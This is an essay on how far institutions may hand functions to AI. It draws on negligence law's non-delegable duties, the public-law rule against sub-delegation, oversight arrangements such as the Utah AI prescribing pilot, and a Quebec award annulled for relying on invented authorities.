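# Non-delegable duties and principled stopping points for handing decisions to AI

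## What is handed over when a machine decides

Delegation means giving another agent a task or decision that one would otherwise handle oneself. It is usually uncontroversial, and governments, hospitals and firms could not work without it, but law and moral philosophy both set limits. In negligence law some duties are non-delegable, so the holder may give the work to someone else but remains liable if that person does it badly. In public law, officials to whom a power has been delegated often may not delegate it further (sub-delegation). The nondelegation doctrine of US constitutional law bars Congress from giving away its legislative power.

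Judges and scholars worked out these limits for people who delegate to other people. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the same work, so institutions have to ask which functions they may hand to a machine, who remains responsible when they do, and whether they should stop delegating at some point. The answers depend a good deal on what is handed over, because "letting the machine do it" can mean several things.

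### Four things an office can pass on

A person or an office can delegate a task, a decision, accountability for the result, and the choice of what to delegate.

People who use AI already keep the task apart from the decision. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 possible uses, from travel booking to emotional support. One respondent wanted an assistant to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The assistant does the work there and the person makes the commitment. Of the written answers that the researchers could code, 48.0% asked for the AI to carry out the task on its own, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, and about a quarter asked for both. (Only respondents with some willingness to involve AI saw the open question, so the figures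 leave out anyone who would refuse altogether.)

But delegating a task can also mean delegating decisions. AI agents, which carry out several steps on a user's behalf, work from vague instructions, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that this gives them more discretion over how to do the job. Somebody who tells an agent to book a sensible flight also lets it decide what counts as sensible. The same problem arises in public bodies. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions denied making automated decisions. It said that it automated only "rules-based processing steps" and left the decisions to the Secretary of State, as the law requires. JUSTICE replied that the automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decision-making. If an automated step records the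 wrong income, for example, an official who relies on it will reach the wrong decision, even if the department calls the step "processing".

A person can remain answerable for a decision that a machine makes. This means having to explain the result, correct it and, where the law says so, pay for it. Under the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, benefit decisions can come from an officer or from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

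Writers disagree about whether responsibility could ever move to the machine itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and allows either party to be an AI. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2026) argues that responsibility attaches to the people who delegate and design, never to the artifact. This conclusion depends on a strict definition of moral agency, which requires intention and an understanding of norms, and someone who rejects the definition need not accept the conclusion. The DeepMind definition has a practical difficulty, because a human contractor has money and a reputation to lose, and it is unclear what an AI agent would lose.

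Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, argue that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. In their view, people can hand over a decision when a reason such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, but they should always be able to override the delegation, as a pilot does by switching off the autopilot. Floridi and Cowls call this "deciding to decide again".

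In practice people often make this choice without noticing. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, use a single term for the decisions about what a system may do, with how much authority, under what oversight, and how control is handed back. They complain that developers bury these decisions in prompts and software settings. A programmer who sets a default may therefore settle a question that the head of the organisation never considered. Machines can also make the choice. Tomašev and colleagues describe AI agents that split up a job and delegate the pieces to other agents or to people, and point to ride-hailing and logistics, where software already allocates work to human drivers.

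### How much the person still does

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, distinguishes an agent's authority (the decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). The same decision can be handed to a machine with a great deal of human involvement or with none, and four arrangements cover most of that range.

When a machine only gives advice, a person makes the decision, drawing on whatever else they know. For example, a navigation app suggests a route, but a driver who has heard about roadworks takes another.

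With a human in the loop, the machine produces a finished decision that takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, an appointment assistant finds a slot and waits for approval before booking it.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person steps in. A spam filter, for example, moves a message to the junk folder without the owner's approval, but the owner can retrieve it from there. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts this as having a human on the loop as long as people can override the filter afterwards.

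With full automation, the machine's output and its consequences take effect without human involvement or oversight. For example, when a mail server discards suspect messages before delivery, the recipient never learns they existed and so cannot override the decision.

Writers do not use these labels consistently. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), an introductory guide, uses "human on the loop" for a nurse who weighs a model's output against her own judgement and overrules it before anything happens to the patient. Many people would say that the model was giving advice, or that the nurse was a human in the loop. It is safer to ask when the machine's output takes effect and who could have stopped it than to rely on the label.

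Organisations often choose an arrangement based on how quickly decisions must be made. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends prior approval when decisions are far apart in time, as in planning a trajectory, and supervision when a human could not decide fast enough. Cost and confidence in the system also matter, so the arrangement can change over the life of a single product.

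A pilot programme in Utah shows such a change. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its app to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's plan. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Moving to each new stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same overall progression but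 gives shorter review intervals, daily and then weekly.

The pilot starts with a human in the loop. In the middle stage, the human is on the loop only in a weak sense, because a review several days later can correct the treatment but cannot prevent the first dose. By the end, no physician will review most routine prescriptions before or after they reach the patient, although patients can message a physician. The campaign group Public Citizen objected to pilots of this design some months earlier in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), on the grounds that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

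Advice can influence decisions more than it seems to, though it looks like the mildest of the four arrangements. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the menu of options "can acquire real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off". IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the same British department is testing a model that identifies claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for staff to review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. That may be true of the decisions on each claim, but if staff review mainly the claims that the model picks, the model strongly influences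 who gets reviewed.

### A benefits office with six functions

An invented public benefits office will serve as the running example. It pays money to people on low incomes, and it has six functions:

1. Sorting post and checking forms. Someone opens each letter, sends it to the right desk and makes sure that the form has a signature and the right documents.
2. Computing an entitlement from fixed rules. Income, rent and number of children go in, and a weekly amount comes out.
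3. Deciding a hardship request that needs discretion. A claimant's boiler has failed in January, and the rules permit an extra payment without requiring one.
4. Hearing an appeal. A claimant says that the office got it wrong, and someone has to listen and rule.
5. Writing the eligibility rules. How much in savings is too much? Who counts as a member of the household?
6. Deciding which of these functions to automate, and whether to reverse that.

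Function 1 is almost purely a task. Function 2 produces a decision, but the facts fully determine it. Functions 3 and 4 require judgement about a particular person, while function 5 binds every claimant at once, including people who have not yet applied. Function 6 is the choice of what to hand over. Whoever holds it can take back hardship requests if automating them produces bad results. But if the office automates function 6 itself, no one can take it back unless someone has kept a way to override the machine.

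All of this is close to what governments already do. Britain's 1998 Act covers function 2, and Australia has a similar provision. The guide that Services Australia publishes for its benefits staff cites a section that lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Function 3 is legally riskier, and Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns that a benefits system without human oversight may unlawfully restrict or delegate an official's discretion.

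Function 6 also has real holders, and they do not always agree. Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only by working with the agency that regulates the industry. Others can still object after those two bodies agree. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about a different prescribing pilot, run with the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The doctors on the board and the officials who had signed the agreement were, in effect, disputing who gets a say over function 6.

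### The question, and what would count as an answer

Suppose the office buys a system that sorts the post faster than its clerks and with fewer mistakes. Better results are a good reason to use it, but that reason isn't specific to post. It also applies to function 2 if another system computes entitlements more accurately, and to function 3 if a third handles hardship requests more fairly and consistently than tired officials do. Nothing about the reason excludes appeals or rule-writing, so it is unclear why better results would justify automating function 1 but not function 6.

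This kind of reasoning is an extension argument, the claim that the reason for handing one function to AI applies equally to every other. Its most extreme conclusion is handover, which means giving AI systems lasting control over how a society is governed. Handover became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026.

For a long time, one could answer that machines were not good enough. As of late 2026, that answer applies to fewer tasks every few months. AI agents plan and carry out jobs with many steps, including bookings and payments, and they can direct other agents. In Utah an AI prescribes medicine, and according to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments for a mild condition, so this doesn't show that a machine could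 hear appeals well. But an office whose only reason for hearing appeals itself is that machines are bad at it will have to reconsider each time they improve.

A stopping point is a limit on handing functions to AI, based on a reason that permits some functions and excludes others. For the limit to be principled, the people proposing it must first state that reason. The claim that appeals need a human is only a conclusion until they support it with a reason, such as that a person who loses money is entitled to be heard by someone who must answer for the ruling. This counts as a reason even if it turns out not to be a good one.

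The reason must also distinguish the work a machine may do from the work it may not, and many popular reasons fail to do this. Reserving important decisions for people would divide the work quite differently from how defenders of that view expect, because the weekly amount that function 2 produces may decide whether a family can pay its rent, whereas an appeal under function 4 may concern a few pounds. Other reasons exclude too much. If machines may not act for the office because they do not truly understand what they are doing, the same reason would bar them from sorting the post.

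The limit also must not depend on habit. People tend to accept the automation they grew up with and resist whatever is new, so a limit based on present discomfort will shift as the discomfort fades, even if no one has given an argument for moving it. One test is to imagine an office where machines have always heard the appeals and people have always sorted the post. A principled limit would give the staff of that office a reason to change.

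A limit can pass all of these tests and still be temporary. An office has good reason to keep function 3 if the system makes more mistakes than its officers on hardship requests, but only while that remains true. The limit also doesn't have to permit everything below one point on the list and forbid everything above it. The office might let a machine draft eligibility rules for elected politicians to vote on, but keep it out of appeals. It might let a machine advise on hardship requests but require an officer to decide them, or let the machine decide but require an officer to answer for the result.

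## Who stays liable: non-delegable duties in negligence law

Negligence law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. In developing it, judges have long allowed an arrangement in which one person hands work to another but stays liable for the result.

### The ordinary rule and its exceptions

People are normally liable only for their own carelessness. The main exception is vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. It doesn't extend to independent contractors, who run their own businesses. If a homeowner hires a reputable plumber and the plumber drops a wrench on a visitor's foot, the visitor has a claim against the plumber and usually none against the homeowner.

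This rule can leave a victim with nobody to sue. The English Court of Appeal applied it in June 2026 in *Burger v Risk Solutions BG Ltd*, a claim over an assault by door staff at a pub. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Burger v Risk Solutions*, the staff worked for a security contractor that went into liquidation and then ceased to exist. A lower court had ordered the pub company, JD Wetherspoon, to pay Mr Burger £69,775.50, but the appeal judges agreed that Wetherspoon was not vicariously liable.

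English courts make an exception to the rule for some hazardous work. A person who hires a contractor to do something exceptionally dangerous, or something that endangers people in a public place, may be liable for the contractor's carelessness. The earliest reported case is from 1861. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court's leading modern judgment on non-delegable duties, Lord Sumption said that many of these decisions rest on "arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards". He was more sympathetic to another exception, for duties to protect a vulnerable person in one's care.

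### The swimming lesson

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl went with her class to a public pool in Basildon, Essex, for a swimming lesson during school hours. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor, Beryl Stopford, whom the council had hired to provide lessons. The girl got into difficulties, and someone found her "hanging vertically in the water". She survived with a serious brain injury.

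The girl claimed that the teacher and lifeguard had been negligent and that the council was liable for their negligence. The council did not employ either woman, so the claim against it depended on a non-delegable duty. The lower courts struck out that claim, ruling that the council did not owe her such a duty on the facts alleged. The Supreme Court restored it. No court had yet established the facts, so the judges decided only what duty the council would owe if the allegations were true.

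Leaving the hazard cases aside, Lord Sumption identified five features of a non-delegable duty:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection, like a patient, a prisoner or a child. The girl was ten.
2. A relationship that existed before the accident puts the claimant in the defendant's care, and the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect her. Her parents had entrusted her to the school, which had authority over her.
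3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs the duty. Neither the girl nor her parents had any say in the use of a contractor.
4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, who takes over the care of the claimant for that purpose. Swimming was part of the teaching that the school had undertaken to provide, and the school passed both the lesson and control of the children to Stopford's business.
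5. The third party is negligent in that very function, and not in some side matter. The allegations concerned the way the two women taught and watched the swimmers.

These features exclude many cases. A school that takes its pupils to the zoo is not liable for a zookeeper's negligence, because it did not undertake to run the zoo. Lord Sumption also approved an earlier ruling that an education authority was not liable for a taxi firm's negligence. The authority's only duty was to arrange and fund the journeys, and it had done so.

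The invented benefits office probably falls outside the doctrine too. Its claimants depend on it for money, but it has no custody of them or control over their persons. If its software miscalculates a payment, they will need another legal basis for a claim.

Lady Hale tested the result with three imaginary girls, each hurt through similar carelessness in a similar swimming lesson. The first attends a fee-paying school and can sue under the contract. The second attends a state school that employs its own swimming teachers, so she can rely on vicarious liability. The third attends a state school that uses a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she could not sue her school. Lady Hale thought ordinary people would find these different outcomes baffling.

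The legal scholar Glanville Williams had objected to such duties in 1956. He thought only whoever was at fault should be liable, and pointed out that contractors are often richer than the people who hire them. Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Both descriptions fit parts of the AI industry, where a hospital might buy a tool from one of the world's largest companies or from a start-up that goes out of business within three years.

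### Handing over the work and keeping the liability

The name "non-delegable duty" is misleading. Local Government Lawyer's *A new battle ground* reports a remark by Lord Justice Laws, who heard the Woodland case in the Court of Appeal, that negligence law has no delegable duties of care. Everyone who owes a duty of care keeps it, but a non-delegable duty covers more. Someone with an ordinary duty must be careful in whatever they do themselves, including choosing a contractor. If the duty is non-delegable, they must also make sure that the contractor is careful, and they are liable if the contractor isn't.

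So a party with a non-delegable duty may delegate the work but cannot escape liability by doing so. The council was free to hire a swimming contractor and could have required the contractor to reimburse it for any claim, but the girl could still sue the council.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, went further in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938), a case about an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Lord Macmillan held that the owner of a business "cannot divest himself of this duty" but may perform it through somebody else, and must do so if the work calls for technical management that he isn't qualified to provide. An owner could therefore be legally bound to hand over the work and still be liable if the manager, however competent, failed to take reasonable care to make the system safe. Lord Wright said in the same case that casual negligence by a manager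 or fellow worker, such as a brief failure to keep equipment in order, would not breach the duty.

Australian judges have put the point more strongly. In *Commonwealth v Introvigne* (1982), Justice Mason said that neither a school authority's duty "nor its performance" could be delegated. Taken literally, this would have stopped the Commonwealth from letting New South Wales run its school, but the court held the Commonwealth liable for a pupil's injury without ordering it to take the school back.

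The case closest to machinery is *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). In *Torts*, Berman (1969) summarised it as holding a car owner liable for the negligence of an independent contractor who had failed to maintain her brakes to the legal standard. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Harris v. Irish Truck Lines* (1974) that it had reached this result because badly maintained brakes create a grave risk of serious injury. It had declined to impose strict liability, which would have made owners pay for every brake failure, even if nobody had been careless.

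That refusal mattered in *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), which the same court decided on the same day as *Maloney*. A driver's brakes failed without warning and he hit a stationary car. A garage had overhauled them about six months earlier, and a service station had apparently adjusted them some five weeks before the crash. The brakes failed because a brake line ruptured. The line had an old soldered repair that an expert called "very amateurish", and nobody knew who had done it. The court sent the case back to let the driver try to prove that the defect existed before he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection would have revealed it. If he succeeded, neither he nor anyone he had hired would have been negligent, so he would not have breached his duty.

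In both cases a machine failed, and the judges looked for a person whose carelessness had caused the failure. The driver in *Clark* also had to prove that he had not been negligent, because he had broken a statutory rule about brakes. A patient who sues a hospital normally has to prove negligence herself, which is harder when it is unclear how the machine works.

### Australia widens the duty

In *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that a non-delegable duty could not cover a delegate's intentional crimes. The court overruled that limit on 11 February 2026 in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), by a majority of five to two according to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026). A priest had sexually abused a child in 1969, and the court held his diocese liable. Circosta, Gilbert and Nair (2026), in *High Court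 Appeal (Judgment)*, explain that suing for breach of a non-delegable duty was important to victims because an earlier ruling had limited vicarious liability to employees, which shut out many claims about abuse by clergy and volunteers.

The diocese could be liable without knowing that this particular priest was dangerous, because bishops in 1969 ought to have known of a general risk that priests would abuse children. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) calls this liability strict, whereas Circosta and colleagues stress that an institution is liable only if it or its delegate failed to take reasonable care. The two accounts are compatible because an institution that is not itself at fault can still be liable if its delegate failed to take reasonable care.

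The ruling already applies beyond churches. Woodmore and Wong describe a later judgment that applied it to a coal company, which was responsible for the care taken by a man it had delegated to drive one of its workers. In *AA*, Justice Edelman wrote that the principle also covers organisations that take responsibility for other people's property.

English law has not changed in a comparable way. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, still define a non-delegable duty by Lord Sumption's five features, and add that such duties are rare.

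### An AI system at the hospital door

The most detailed English guidance on AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement, published on 7 July 2026 according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it. The statement does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

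The statement gives the example of an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. As *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains, diagnosis is an integral part of the care the Trust has undertaken to provide, so the Trust cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. It can pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer.

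Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is a harder case. Suppose a woman with chest pain arrives at an emergency department and describes her symptoms to an AI system. The system puts her in the queue for minor complaints, and she has a heart attack in the waiting room.

As a patient, she is vulnerable in the required sense. The hospital accepted her into its care when it registered her at the desk, the moment Lord Denning emphasised in a 1951 hospital case. If she had used the hospital's app at home, it would be less clear that the hospital had taken charge of her. She also had no control over how the hospital sorts its patients. If it had given her the option of a nurse instead, its lawyers might argue that she chose the machine, although someone in that much pain would struggle to compare the two.

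Triage is part of emergency care, just as diagnosis is. But Lord Sumption's test also requires a third party who took over the patient's care and provided it negligently. The software that put her in the wrong queue cannot be that third party, because it is not a legal person.

### Whether a tool can be a delegate

According to the taskforce, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that another person commits, and an AI system isn't a person in law. By the same logic, it cannot be a negligent third party. A court would have to fit the triage system into the doctrine in some other way.

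A court could treat the developer as the delegate. The patient would then have to show that the developer was careless in building or testing the system. According to Mandagere, a negligence claim may not succeed if even a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict the failure. The developer may also never have taken over her care. A company that runs the triage desk remotely is much like Stopford's swimming business, but one that licenses a program for the hospital's own computers is more like the firm that made the swimming floats.

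Alternatively, a court could find that the hospital did the triage itself, using a tool, and so delegated nothing. The trial lawyer Rick Wagner takes a similar view in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). He discusses Colossus, a program that American insurers used from the late 1990s to value injury claims. The insurers called it advisory, but according to Wagner, courts and regulators treated it as part of the insurers' own conduct. On this view a hospital can't blame the machine, but it is liable only for its own carelessness in choosing, setting up and supervising the system. A patient can't recover from the hospital if it did all of that carefully.

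It would be odd if the hospital owed her nothing when a carefully chosen machine put her in the wrong queue, since it would have had to pay if a careless agency nurse had made the same mistake, however carefully it had picked the agency.

The taskforce tries to avoid this. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that a Trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking every reasonable step to keep patients safe. Lord Sumption's features support that conclusion if the developer's negligence caused the fault. If nobody was negligent, they don't support it, and *Clark* weighs against it.

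A court could close the gap by judging the output. If no competent triage nurse would have sent this woman to that queue, she did not receive reasonable care, whoever or whatever did the sorting. This approach would treat patients alike, as Lady Hale wanted for her three schoolgirls. It would also make the hospital liable even when no human was at fault, and Lord Sumption warned against the exception "eating up the rule" that liability follows fault. Few AI cases have reached the English courts, so the question remains open.

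Some patients may have no claim against anyone until a court settles the question (philosophers call a related worry a responsibility gap). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a doctor who reasonably relies on an AI system that turns out to be wrong. The claim against the doctor fails, so the patient may turn to the maker. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it probably does not cover software on its own. The Act might therefore cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review the definition of a product.

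### Whether a better machine creates a duty to use it

A hospital that refuses to use AI may also face claims. If the triage system misses fewer heart attacks than the nurses do, a patient whom a nurse sends to the wrong queue could argue that the hospital should have used the system.

The taskforce accepts that such claims could succeed. Its examples include a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours, and a solicitor who never tells a client that AI could help to review a large volume of documents. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the professional did, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, expects the standard to rise as more of the profession adopts these tools. A&O Shearman is more doubtful because it thinks professionals should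 be able to use their own judgement when choosing between suitable tools. It expects liability mainly where the tool could have made a major difference to the outcome.

The legal scholar Amelie Sophie Berz argues in *From Optional to Obligatory* (Oxford Law Blogs) that better statistics alone do not create a duty to use AI. To decide whether someone was careless, a court weighs the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the usefulness of what the defendant was doing. A doctor who knows only that a system scored well in testing cannot estimate the risk of using it. The test patients may have differed from hers, and the system may make systematic errors about patients like hers. She also has to compare the system with her own judgement, which may be better or worse than that of the average doctor in the study. Choosing a drug does not require this comparison,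 because a drug is not an alternative to the doctor's own reasoning.

Berz therefore thinks a duty to use a system usually requires information about its training data, design and limitations. A duty to follow a particular recommendation requires some way to check how the system reached it. Guidance from a public body could also create a duty, since the body can evaluate the system in ways a single doctor cannot.

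This argument is persuasive for a doctor deciding whether to overrule a machine about one patient, but weaker for a hospital. An emergency department sees thousands of people a year, so it could run the triage system alongside its nurses, without acting on its output, and compare both with what later happened to the patients. If the system clearly did better over many months, the hospital could no longer rely on Berz's objection, which depends on not knowing how the machine would perform on the hospital's own patients.

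Even then, a patient would have to prove that the system would probably have caught her condition in time. The taskforce also considers failing to oversee an AI system's outputs likely to be negligent. A hospital with a good enough triage system might therefore have to use it, supervise it and accept liability for its mistakes, much as Lord Macmillan's unqualified owner had to appoint a manager and answer for him.

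## Who must exercise the power: the rule against sub-delegation

A hospital with a non-delegable duty may have others do the work, but it remains liable for their mistakes. Public law is stricter about some powers. When a statute gives an official a power to decide, the official may have to use it personally, and a decision by anyone else can be void even if it was sensible. Lawyers call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, Latin for "a delegate may not delegate".

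The English Court of Appeal applied the rule against sub-delegation in *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). A statutory scheme gave a local board the power to discipline dockworkers, but the board left this to its port manager. He suspended several men, and the court held that the suspensions had no legal effect, without requiring the men to show that he had treated them unfairly.

### The steps of the test

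Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a law firm's article about AI in tribunals, takes the Canadian version of the test from *Morton v Canada*, a Federal Court judgment of 2015. It has three steps:

1. Does the power involve discretion, rule-making or ruling on a dispute? If it does, courts presume that the holder may not sub-delegate it. Purely administrative work, which needs no significant judgement, falls outside the rule.
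2. Does a statute permit sub-delegation, either expressly or by implication? If so, the presumption gives way.
3. Has the holder given the sub-delegate criteria for the decision? Even with a statute's permission, the sub-delegate must work within standards, rules and conditions. A court will reject an arrangement that leaves them free to decide however they like.

At the invented benefits office, the rule lets the office delegate handling the post and calculating entitlements from fixed rules, because neither needs much judgement. It restricts the delegation of hardship requests, appeals and rule-writing. (How much lawmaking power a legislature may give away in the first place is a separate constitutional question.) Choosing what to automate probably involves discretion too, so the office would need a statute that permits it to leave that choice to software.

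Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that a statute allowing an official to delegate to a human decision-maker does not necessarily allow delegation to an automated system. He pointed out that legislators have often not thought about automation when creating these powers, even in modern statutes. Judges then have to work out how the powers apply to automated systems.

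A conventional computer program can't depart from its criteria, which makes the third step look easy but conflicts with another rule of public law, the rule against "fettering" a discretion. An official with a discretionary power may follow a policy but must be willing to listen to someone whose case is unusual. A program that pays for boilers only in households with children under five would reject a pensioner with pneumonia without anyone considering whether to make an exception. Sales suggested that it may be unlawful to automate such decisions without oversight from the person who holds the power, and that AI might have to be limited to flagging cases for that person.

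A modern language model could read the pensioner's letter and take the pneumonia into account, which weakens the fettering objection. But a system that weighs unforeseen reasons is exercising discretion, and the first step of the test bars the office from delegating discretion unless a statute permits it, however capable the system is.

Officials may still take advice. According to Sales, someone who consults an adviser has not delegated the decision unless the adviser in effect dictates it. English judges have treated a Home Secretary who rubber-stamped other people's advice as having made no decision of his own. Sales would probably accept an official's use of AI if the official had considered all the relevant data, had the authority and competence to change the result, and exercised real oversight. Experiments can test whether people exercise real oversight when they have a machine's answer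 in front of them.

### Officials who act as the minister

If courts applied the maxim literally, government would stop working, because statutes give ministers far more powers than they could use in person. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld officials' requisition of a factory for the war effort, although the minister had not considered the matter himself. The court reasoned that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted in FTB Chambers, 2020). Officials may therefore act in the minister's name, and the minister is responsible for what they do. In law this isn't sub-delegation, because the official's decision counts as the minister's own.

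Some decisions are too serious for a minister to leave to someone else. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have personally decided whether to detain the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial in 1973. A junior minister had made the order. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* explains that the court looked at the framework of the legislation, its wording and the gravity of the consequences. Landmark Chambers wrote that the more serious the consequences, the more likely it is that Parliament wanted the minister alone to decide. Daly doubts that the judgment will change much, because he thinks it fits the earlier cases.

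Sales said nobody can assume that software could act as the minister in the same way. The practical reason for the Carltona principle, the number of decisions, is if anything a better argument for software than for officials, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer system just as for a clerk. However, the official in Carltona considered the matter on the minister's behalf, whereas if the department fully automates a decision, no one there has considered it.

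The department might reply that the official who runs the system makes the decisions and merely uses software to do it. This is convincing if the official looks at each case, but hard to believe if the official only switched the system on and it has since refused 40,000 claims. Whatever the answer for routine claims, *Adams* makes it very unlikely that software could order someone's detention, since a junior minister could not.

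### An award with five invented authorities

In April 2026 a Quebec Superior Court judge applied the maxim to generative AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an arbitration award drafted by AI.

Centre de Santé Osman, a private business that houses and cares for adults, signed agreements with a public health authority in Montreal in August 2019. Its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman claimed C$1,225,000 for the period in between, when it said it had places available. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one on 1 August 2024.

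The dispute went to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties had chosen from a list of ten. The authority asked him to dismiss the claim because the notice was late. ARIHQ and Osman replied that the 90-day limit was invalid, since Quebec law gives people three years to sue and does not let contracts change that period. The arbitrator heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August.

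He supported his legal analysis with five authorities, none of which existed. One was an article attributed to a legal scholar, which nobody could find. Three were court judgments whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The fifth was an earlier arbitration award that had supposedly upheld a 30-day limit in a contract, but the legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that it did not exist. A real decision with a similar number did involve a 30-day limit, but that limit came from a statute. His own award cited other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

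Quebec courts can't annul an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong, so Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument about the three-year period. He added that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable clause requiring notice within 120 days. The arbitrator's conclusion was therefore at least defensible, and he could have cited a real case for it. But courts can annul an award if the arbitrator seriously departed from the parties' agreed procedure. Justice Sheehan annulled the award for this reason on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

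His main argument was that parties who select an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that arbitrator. He also thought that writing reasons improves decisions, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that an award "reflects the opinion of the arbitrators alone", and the public must be able to trust the process. An arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and consult colleagues, but must remain responsible for the drafting.

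Justice Sheehan also listed risks of AI, including invented citations, bias, leaks of confidential information and an inability to exercise discretion. Better technology could reduce several of these. For example, a tribunal could keep its files private by running the system on its own computers. His description of programs that follow fixed logic to a predetermined result fits older software much better than language models. The argument from the parties' choice depends less on the state of the technology, because someone who chose a particular arbitrator doesn't get what they agreed to if a machine decides, however good the machine is.

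No one proved how the arbitrator had used AI, and no expert gave evidence. Justice Sheehan inferred from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had probably delegated his decision-making power and failed to review the result. The health authority pointed to cases in which the Federal Court had upheld immigration decisions although officers had used a program called Chinook. Those cases did not help the health authority, because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. According to the immigration department, Chinook only displays case files in a more convenient form.

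### What the Quebec judgment forbids

Lawyers disagree about whether arbitrators may now use AI to draft at all. Taylor Wessing (2026) reads the judgment strictly, saying that the court set the award aside because the arbitrator had "impermissibly used generative AI in drafting it". Blake (2026) agrees in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. Canadian decision-makers already could not have a party, a lawyer or tribunal staff write their reasons, and she thinks the court added AI to that list. Torkin Manes agrees, saying that AI may do research and clerical work but not the drafting.

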